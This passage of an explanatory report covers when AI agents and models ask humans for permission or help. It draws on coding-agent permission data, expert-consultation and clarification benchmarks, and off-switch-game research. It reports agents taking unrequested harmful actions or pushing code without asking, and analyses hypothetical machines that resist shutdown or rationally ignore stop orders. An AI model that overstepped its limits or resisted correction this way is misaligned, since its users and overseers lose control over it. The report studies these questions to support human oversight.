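### Asking about plans instead of commands

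Claude Code can also draw up a plan before it edits anything and ask the user to approve it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. Asking about a plan is therefore 13 times as likely as asking about an action to change what the agent does next.

Users may reject a plan that isn't dangerous because they prefer another design or have changed their mind about the task. An automated check would miss these reasons. A model can judge quickly and without tiring whether a command would delete a database, since that is mostly a technical question, but the user is the one who knows whether they wanted it deleted.

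The same gap shows up in the check's mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Requests often don't make clear what the user has agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the versions of the code on their own computer, not the ones they share with colleagues. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found far more misses than Anthropic had reported.

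In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attributed such misses to a lack of information. They tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks that didn't state the user's limits. More than 90% of the actions that exceeded those limits broke a rule that wasn't in the request or in anything the agent had looked up. Using a stronger model for the checks did not reliably help, because it couldn't apply a rule it hadn't been given.

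The researchers then stated the limits in each request, such as whose files the agent could delete. The checks' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action outside those limits.

The improvement is probably larger than users would get in practice. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so they were complete, whereas a real user may forget one or not think of it until the agent is about to cross it. Still, the result shows that even a better model would need some information from the user. In the terms used earlier, the overlap between the user's information and the model's stays low until the user shares some of it.

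A limit stated once can also govern hundreds of later actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user tells Claude not to push, or upload, its changes, auto mode's check treats this as a reason to block uploads until the user lifts the restriction. One considered answer at the start may therefore be more useful than a hundred approvals along the way. Auto mode partly works against this by encouraging Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions (see the section on language models and experts).

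### Harmful actions in real sessions

The tester study used planted commands, but Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

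This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. People like Kunsman turn off auto mode for their most sensitive work, so manual sessions may contain more opportunities for serious harm. Less experienced users may also have stayed with manual approval, which was the default at the time.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and about 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. If the flagging rates were equal, auto mode would have far fewer such sessions than manual mode. The comparison gives no evidence that habitual approval makes sessions safer, but it can't establish how much harm the check prevents.

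### Watching the agent and stepping in

Experienced users had begun to abandon approval prompts well before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, in which they approve fewer actions in advance but watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

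Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. They may also have disliked the prompts from the start and taken time to find the setting that removes them. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

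A person who notices that the agent lacks context and supplies it is still giving a human opinion, and a useful one, because the agent doesn't have to know that it needs help. KataGo and the taxis that drove into closed freeway lanes had no such observer, so nobody corrected them while they were confidently wrong. But somebody has to be watching, which is impossible overnight and difficult with four agents running at once.

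An interruption can also come too late. Software developers can undo most of an agent's mistakes by restoring an earlier version of the code, but they may be unable to recover a deleted database or recall an email to a customer. Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because such rules add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That argument is much weaker for irreversible actions, where a human opinion can help only if the agent asks for it beforehand.

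Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, though it could not always tell a real action from a test. An agent that asked permission only before irreversible actions would ask roughly once every 125 actions, which might be few enough for a person to read each request.

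## Language models that choose whether to consult an expert

In most of the cases so far, designers decided when the machine should ask, but a language model often has to decide for itself. The rule from the first section helps only if the model can apply it.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models were told exactly how accurate an expert was and the score penalty for consulting the expert. Many models asked for help even when doing so was certain to lower their overall score.

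### A test with stated prices

Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were tested on 2,291 four-choice exam questions. On each question, a model could choose an answer or consult an expert, whose answer would replace its own. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, whoever gave it. Consulting carried a fixed penalty plus a penalty for waiting.

The expert's stated accuracy was 60%, 80% or 95%, the fee was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the penalty for waiting took six values between 0 and 1.5 points. Each model faced every question under all 54 combinations. The expert was hypothetical, so a consultation scored the stated accuracy minus the fee and the waiting penalty.

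The researchers measured each model's confidence separately, with a prompt that did not mention an expert. They then calibrated it on other questions. If z is the model's calibrated confidence, a the expert's accuracy, c the fee and w the waiting cost, the model should consult when

z < a − c − w.

You et al. call this the expected-score baseline. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer, the expert is 95% accurate, and the fee is 0.1 points.

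| Waiting cost | Expected score if it answers | Expected score if it asks | Score if it asks and the expert is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Ask |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Answer |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Answer |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Answer |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | −0.65 | −0.60 | Answer |

When the penalty for waiting is highest, a model that asks the expert scores less than 0, even if the expert is right. It would score 0 for answering wrongly itself, so asking is a mistake however unsure it is. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the researchers measured the model's confidence correctly.

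### Asking at a certain loss

All seven models still asked the expert at the highest waiting cost, at rates ranging from 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Six of the seven asked more often than they did when waiting had no cost.

Raising the penalty for waiting from 0 to 0.1 points should have reduced how often the models consulted the expert by 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Instead, four of the seven models consulted the expert more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, consulted the expert on 83.9% of the questions on which it was most confident. Under the baseline, no model would have done so on more than 4.9% of such questions.

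The expert's stated accuracy had almost no influence on how often the models asked for help. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

The models did respond to their own uncertainty. When there was no penalty for waiting, they consulted the expert on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth, but only 0% to 52% of those in their most confident tenth. They therefore met part of what the rule requires, but lacked a sensible way to weigh their uncertainty against the expert's accuracy and the penalty for waiting.

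You et al. also ran a simpler test on 46 models from nine developers, with an 80% accurate expert and no fixed fee. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of the models asked in clearly more than 5% of trials, and 16 of those asked in more than half. The set included OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The mistake is therefore common but not universal. These counts don't separate the newer and larger models from the rest, so they don't show whether the mistake becomes less common as models improve.

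### Why the models got the sum wrong

In a separate exercise without exam questions, all seven models identified the cost at least 97% of the time and picked the larger of two numbers at least 98% of the time. But when they had to use the stated accuracies and cost to choose the better action, they were right in only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, compared with the 50% they would have scored by always asking.

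Wording also affected the models' choices. Five of the seven asked the expert more often, by up to 23 percentage points, when told that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake. Perhaps any mention of the expert's reply made the option to consult more prominent, regardless of the delay or the points at stake.

In the exercise, the models chose better when the prompt gave both expected scores, so they didn't have to do the arithmetic. They then chose correctly in 83.4% to 99.7% of trials. But when the researchers added such scores to real science questions, three models got worse at answering the questions. In one setting, the share they could answer correctly without help fell by 6 to 36 percentage points, and no model's overall score clearly improved.

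The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode and read each decision from the first token of the reply, so the models could not work through the sum first. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) found that reasoning can make a large difference. The models they tested predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person.

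If the penalty for a wrong action is four times the penalty for passing the case on, a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made the correct choice 64.7% of the time. Stating the penalties raised this to 75.8%, and also allowing more reasoning raised it to 87.1%. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open model, improved from 62.0% to 78.8% with both changes but barely benefited from either alone.

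Their results also suggest that a model's size does not reliably predict when it will ask for help. GPT-5-mini referred half its cases to a person when its accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. In the Qwen3.5 family, by contrast, the larger model was more cautious. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore unintentionally change how often it consults people.

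### Training a model to choose

You and colleagues tried to correct the behavior by fine-tuning three of the models, which means training them further on a particular task. They measured regret, the expected score a model loses by taking the worse option. On new questions, regret fell by between 59% and 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

The trained models were less consistent, however. An expert who is 95% accurate with a 0.25-point deduction for asking is worth exactly as much as one who is 80% accurate with a 0.10-point deduction, so a model should treat the two offers alike. The researchers gave the models groups of three such equivalent offers. A model's three decisions differed in 5% to 10% of groups before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards.

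A model that always asks is perfectly consistent, so inconsistency is a less serious fault than it sounds. Some of it may come from models that have begun to respond to the terms but don't yet combine them correctly.

Much of the fall in regret may also have come from a better general habit, such as asking less often, rather than from learning to use the terms. In one control, the researchers trained a model on mismatched examples, in which the terms it saw did not belong to the decision it was supposed to learn. The model could not learn to use the terms from these examples, yet its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% for the same model after proper training. A general habit can fail when costs change. At waiting costs above those used in training, regret fell in two of the properly trained models but rose in the third.

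DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had better results when they trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation before deciding. Except for one exact tie, it then chose correctly every time, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. But the prompt gave the model the likely accuracy of its prediction, so it only had to copy that number and multiply. Training had taught it the arithmetic but not how to judge its own accuracy, so when the prompt left out the number, it made up an estimate and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

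### Leaving the choice to an external rule

A developer can also take the decision away from the model. You et al. tested this with eight models on 2,000 trivia questions. The expert was Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. They stored the answers from each model and the expert, and a separate program used the expected-score rule to choose between them.

The program earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. The stored answers were the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from choosing better between them. The program also avoids the problem with the science questions, because the model never sees the scores while working out an answer.

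A version of the program that used only the model's average accuracy, and not its confidence on each question, did at least as well, gaining 0.185 to 0.276 points. If a model is right half the time and the expert 64% of the time, this version always consults the expert when the penalty for doing so is 0.1 points and never does when the penalty is 0.2.

The test gave models little chance to benefit from telling easy cases from hard ones, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier argument that a machine needs that ability. In 7 of the 18 price conditions, the costs were so lopsided that the same choice was best for every question, whatever the model's confidence. The models' stated confidence may also have been a poor guide to which answers were right, and one of the eight models gave the same rating throughout. A hospital with moderate consultation costs and a machine that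 ranks its cases well could gain more from using case-by-case confidence, as the breast-screening systems did.

An external rule requires someone to measure the expert's accuracy and put a price on the expert's time, and the model's and expert's answers must be comparable. These requirements are reasonable for trivia or mammograms, but harder to meet when a user has asked for a new app feature and the agent is unsure what the user meant.

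### What coding agents ask their users

Coding agents often face this kind of doubt. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used a separate sample of completed turns to identify the most common reasons Claude stopped.

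| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Few of these stops are like asking an expert an exam question. The user may be a worse programmer than Claude but still be the only person who has the password, can see the error on the screen or knows which design they prefer.

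Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features, such as the mode for drafting plans, may also affect how often it asks. The data were collected before the switch to auto mode, which discourages such questions.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it asks. *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on long programming tasks for simulated users. Claude Opus 5 asked for input on 55% of turns and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19%, yet they passed almost the same share of tests for the requested features, 52.2% and 51.5%. Hy3, a much cheaper model, asked on 54% of turns and passed only 38.7%. Deng and colleagues credit frequent questions with helping Opus 5 work out what users meant, but asking often seems neither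 necessary nor sufficient for a high pass rate.

Who answers the questions matters more. On the same tasks, the models passed 78.5% of the tests on average when the simulated user was a software architect, but 23.0% when the user could not code. The architect also gave clearer initial requests, so the gap is not due only to the quality of the answers. Still, a technical question has little value if the user can't answer it, so an agent working for a non-coder might do better to ask what the user expects to see on the screen.

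### Agents that guess instead of asking

The models that You and colleagues studied mostly asked for help too often, but agents in the middle of a task often ask too little. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a user describes asking a coding agent for a couple of small changes. The agent made them, then uploaded the work to the shared repository without checking whether the user wanted that.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on 300 programming and database tasks, removing or obscuring three to five essential pieces of information in each. One task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated human, who supplied a missing fact only when asked about it specifically. A task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

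| Model and type of task | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

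The pass rates understate how well the agents asked, because an agent that misses a single fact fails. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four missing facts, it finds all four in only 14% of attempts. But the agents did miss many facts, and they also asked irrelevant questions. On programming tasks, about three quarters of Opus 4.6's questions were irrelevant, and it didn't ask for two thirds of the information it needed. Changing only how often such an agent asks would reduce one of these faults and worsen the other.

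*LHAW* (2026) tested how agents handle incomplete instructions. Among trials in which the agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38%, and Google's Gemini models asked for too little clarification in 31%.

HiL-Bench probably gives different results from the exam experiment because its agents first have to notice that something is missing, often after they have started work. In the exam experiment, You and colleagues offered the expert on every question, so a model only had to decide whether to accept. Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing facts in HiL-Bench when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An external rule that chooses between two finished answers can't help an agent that has filled a gap with a guess and seen no reason to doubt it.

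Instructions can help, but some products benefit more than others. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested complete coding products on the same kind of task. Codex's pass rate was 7% with its standard settings and 53% after the researchers told it that it must ask and would fail otherwise. Its questions rose from an average of 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. The best instructions they found for Claude Code raised its pass rate only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring missing requirements from existing code.

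Training appears more promising. The HiL-Bench researchers rewarded an open model for each question that asked for a missing fact and penalized it for irrelevant ones. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, which is close to the value of information. They adopted this method after finding that models given only written instructions either asked about every request or asked vague questions.

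Newer models score much higher on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. On the December 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77 and GPT-6 Astra 65, compared with 38 for Opus 4.6 and 10 for GPT-5.4. Agents can hardly pass these tasks by guessing, so the newer models must be finding more of the missing facts. But every task has something missing, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent would also ask for help when a request is complete.

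## The off-switch game: deferring when the goal is uncertain

In most of the earlier cases, the human could supply a fact, such as what a physical examination had found or what a "quick" pit stop meant. A machine can also be uncertain about what counts as a good result. A Go program has a fixed goal, but a machine that serves people may remain uncertain about its goal however accurate its predictions become. That would give it a lasting reason to ask.

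In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, devised the off-switch game to study when a machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop them because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the game, uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason.

### Three moves and a short proof

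The machine is considering one action worth some amount U to the human. The human knows U, but the machine has only probabilities for it. The machine aims to get the human the best result, and it has three moves. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer to the human by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

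Suppose the action is worth 10 with 70% probability and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. A human who always decides correctly would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 7 on average.

In general, a rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Without the human, the machine can get the average of U by acting or 0 by switching itself off. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. This is another case of Good's theorem about free information, with the human's decision as the information.

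The gain from waiting is either the expected harm the human would prevent or the expected benefit the human would allow, whichever is smaller. In the example these are 6 and 7, so the machine gains 6.

Waiting helps only if the human's decision depends on what the action is worth. If a coin toss decided whether to switch the machine off, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the machine should act at once. The game therefore gives a machine a reason to let its user switch it off, but not to accept a random power failure.

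The proof works at any level of confidence short of certainty, but the gain from waiting can be tiny. If the machine is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. Acting would then be better if consulting the human reduced the value of waiting by more than 0.2. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the game's main conclusions hold only if human feedback is free.

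### A human who is sometimes wrong

People also make mistakes about what they want. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6.35 to the machine that is 70% sure, still far more than the 1 it would get by acting. For the machine that is 99% sure, waiting is worth about 9.4, less than the 9.7 it would get by acting.

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
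|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 7.00 | 6.35 | 46% |
| 90% | 7.00 | 9.00 | 8.45 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 9.40 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 9.49 | 0.2% |

The machine should stop waiting for this human once it is more than about 97.4% sure that an action is good. Over 1,000 decisions at 99% confidence, the human would stop 9 or 10 of the 10 bad actions, saving about 190, but would also stop about 50 of the 990 good ones, losing about 495. So the forum commenter's crossover still occurs when the goal is uncertain, once the machine's estimate of the person's wishes is more accurate than the person's answers.

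*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) makes the same point with an example adapted from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the answer Rob hears is always right. If that answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. It might be wrong because Rob mishears Alice, or because she lies about her wishes, even to herself.

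Neth explains that Good's theorem still holds here, because it assumes that the machine may ignore the answer, whereas a machine that defers must follow it. In the 99% case, for example, a "stop" from the human who errs 5% of the time lowers the machine's confidence only to 84%. Going ahead is still worth about 5.2, compared with 0 for stopping. A machine free to ignore the order would therefore be willing to hear it but would go ahead anyway, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

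### Obedience and its price

If the machine's probabilities are right, ignoring the order is the better choice. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that we sometimes want a machine to disobey. A self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

Milli and colleagues model a human who gives a machine an order at every step. The machine uses each order to estimate what the human wants, then acts on that estimate. A machine that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a machine with a correct model does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better unless the human never errs. As it learns the human's preferences, it ends up following only the orders that are right.

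The result depends on the machine's model including the features of an outcome that the human might care about. A booking assistant that considers price and location but not noise would treat Alice's refusal of a cheap, central, but noisy hotel as a mistake. In simulations where the machine's model lacked some of the relevant features, the machine disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Machines whose models also included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than machines that always obeyed.

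Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period. The machine obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether its model can explain each one. If too many look irrational, the model is probably missing something, and the machine keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and worsened them only slightly when none were. The researchers conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

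### When the machine's picture of the goal is wrong

The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify the goal correctly. The machine could start out unsure, and people could correct it. But Neth points out that once human answers can mislead, the machine's behavior depends on the probabilities it starts with, and these may be as hard to get right as the goal itself.

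Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works out what a simple programming error could do. A risky action is worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. In 10% of machines, a flipped sign causes the machine to calculate 54 instead of −50. These machines rank the risky action above the safe one whatever they learn about the user, because they calculate that it is worth at least 2 to anyone.

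In 5% of games, a faulty machine meets a user whom the risky action harms. It ignores the user's orders and causes a loss of 50, which averages 2.5 per game over all games. No other game is worth more than 2, so the rest can't make up for this loss. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. A faulty machine still expects more from carrying on because, although it is unsure which kind of user it has, both kinds seem to it to want the risky action.

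The result changes if engineers hard-code the machine to shut down on command. The user can order the safe action and then shut the machine down if it disobeys. Working machines yield 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.

The protection fails again if the machine can avoid the situations where it would receive the command. Carey tries to fix this by rewarding the machine for shutting down, but a large reward makes working machines shut down too. If the reward exactly equals what the machine would have gained by continuing, even the slightest advantage gives it a reason to avoid the command. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The machine must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module.

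Carey also shows how a faulty machine could pass the trial period that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose the machine can't tell two actions apart, and the human always orders the better one. The machine treats both as the same action, so it predicts the human's orders perfectly and concludes that its model is sound. After the trial, it may carry out the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the machine could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

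### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a more general objection, the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers in order to learn has no reason to defer once it has finished learning. If it can foresee that point, it may also have a reason to resist being switched off before then.

The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. In the post's example, a machine thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch.

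The machine now rules out blue paperclips. If it guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they really want. That is better than guessing as long as people would achieve more than half of what the machine could achieve if it knew the answer. With a million possibilities instead of two, a much smaller fraction would be enough.

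Yudkowsky replies that the machine could instead refuse to be switched off, find out which of its possible goals is right, and pursue that one. By the machine's own standard, this is better than leaving the job to people. If people want something that was never among those possible goals, the machine's initial uncertainty won't stop it from pursuing the wrong goal with full confidence.

Russell answers that a sensible machine would never have such a short list. It should start with weak assumptions that leave some probability for every goal people might have, and narrow them down gradually. In the off-switch game, such a machine proposes an action and waits unless it is already certain what the human will decide. Continuing to observe is also an action, and people may object to it, for example if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Russell sees no problem with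 observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky responds that a machine will stop asking, even while uncertain, once it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of getting it. It then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects that, under any learning rule anyone now knows how to write down, this average will be far from what people want. His condition for stopping is the rule for consultations from the first section. A machine can follow that rule perfectly and still stop asking too early if it misjudges what it could learn from the next answer.

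Russell also argues that a small error would be tolerable. If pursuing the machine's version of the goal gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they are probably better off than if they had tried by themselves. But that figure measures the error by its results. A description of human wishes that is 99.9% complete could still lead to a terrible result if it leaves out something people can't do without.

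Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much it helps to have the machine learn the goal. Russell compares it to writing a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a learning rule is probably much simpler than a full list of human wishes. But he thinks a machine with a perfect rule would never need correcting, while one with a slightly wrong rule wouldn't let people correct it.

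According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the main question is whether a machine could end up with a wrong idea of human wishes that no evidence would correct. In Carey's invented example, a flipped sign causes an error that no order from the user could correct. The example doesn't show how common such errors would be, but it does show that one bug is enough to cause one, and Russell's answer requires designers to avoid every bug of this kind.

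### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a machine can have good reason not to wait for the human, even when the human never makes a mistake. In their example, an AI assistant writes code to delete files from a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

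| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code it wrote. A user with version 1.0 would refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, while a user with version 2.0 would agree, because running it is worth 2. The average result is 1.

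The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code. It sometimes runs older code on a new system, for a payoff of -1, but it avoids the crash, which has a payoff of -5, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, therefore, the assistant acts without asking the user half the time.

An assistant can defer less when users know more. In a variant of the example, there are three possible systems. If users know only whether theirs is a version 1 or a version 2, the assistant's best policy is always to wait, which gives an average payoff of 1. If users know the exact version, the best policy is to wait only half the time, and the average payoff rises to 1.33.

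In both examples, the assistant doesn't ask because the user can't see what it sees. If it could tell the user which code it had written, the user could decide correctly every time, and the average in the first example would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can share everything it has observed never loses anything by leaving the decision to a rational human. If it can share only part, better communication may make it defer less. Before asking for permission, a machine should therefore tell the person as much of what it knows as they have time to take in.

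### Machines that avoid information

All these arguments assume that the machine will try to learn what people prefer. Neth doubts that every machine will, because real machines may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcome instead of simply maximizing expected utility, and a machine built on one of them may refuse free information because it could be misleading. A developer might choose such a design for good reasons, since many people are cautious in the same way.

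The theorem also requires the machine to update correctly, and that too is more than we can expect. Calculating exact probabilities in large problems takes so much computation that real machines have to approximate, and a sufficiently advanced machine would know this about itself. Neth shows that if a machine has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information. This doesn't mean that such situations are common, but Neth answers that a single failure to defer could be irreversible and that nobody has shown failures to be rare.

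Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that machines will defer. Assumptions strong enough to allow a proof may not hold for real machines, but weakening them to cover more machines leaves little that can be proved. For example, we can't use a theorem about ideal decision-makers to predict when the language models that asked for help despite a guaranteed loss will accept correction.

### Accepting correction as a rule

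A developer can instead require the machine to accept correction, whether or not it expects to learn anything from the person correcting it. Carey's hard-coded shutdown is one version. A company can also write this requirement into the standards it sets for its models, as Microsoft AI does in its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026).

Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the code would require Microsoft's models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts. The industry's best-known constitution is the one Anthropic published for its Claude models.

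Microsoft's draft would also have its models count any violation of the code as a failure. In the off-switch game, a machine that ignores a "stop" can still gain 10 if the action turns out well, so it can weigh that possible gain against the order. If a violation counts as failure, finishing the task can't make up for it, so the machine doesn't need to work out whether the human is right 95% or 99% of the time.

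*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. It is too early to know how well models will follow it. A model must also still follow a written rule after training, and Carey's examples show that "never resist shutdown" must cover more than ignoring the order. A machine also resists if it arranges its work so that nobody is in a position to give the order.

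The rule must also specify whose orders count, because a car that obeys everyone will obey a child. The rule must also include a safe way to stop. The off-switch game assumes that being switched off is harmless, but driverless taxis that stopped in San Francisco's traffic lanes held up an ambulance.

### Why confidence is a poor reason for an exemption

The obvious objection to a fixed rule of deferring is that it wastes good decisions. A machine that is rightly 99% sure gets a value of 9.7 by acting and about 9.4 by waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time, a loss of about 3%. Microsoft accepted this kind of tradeoff in principle in 2025, when it said it would put human control first at the expense of maximum capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

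High confidence shouldn't exempt a machine from deferring, because that confidence comes from the same model of human wishes that the human is supposed to check. Such an exemption would have covered the faulty machines in Carey's game, which are as confident as the working ones. It would also have covered KataGo when it estimated its chance of winning at above 99% while its stones were about to be captured.

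Suppose a machine reports 99% confidence, but the true figure may be only 70%. At 70%, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 6.35. The rule makes the machine wait, which gains 5.35 if the true figure is 70% and loses about 0.3 if it is 99%. The rule is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 5% chance that the true figure is 70%.

A perfectly rational machine would include that 5% in its estimate and report about 97.5% instead of 99%, which is roughly where waiting becomes worthwhile. The rule is for machines that can't do this reliably. Neth gives an example with higher stakes, also taken from Russell, in which a machine is quite confident in a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. If it is wrong about whether people would accept that, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

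A rule about accepting correction can let the machine act without asking first, as long as it stops when told to. Suppose a person watching it stops half of the bad actions in time and wrongly stops 1% of the good ones.

| Rule | Average value if 99% is correct | Average value if the true figure is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Acts and ignores orders to stop | 9.70 | 1.00 |
| Asks first and obeys the answer | 9.40 | 6.35 |
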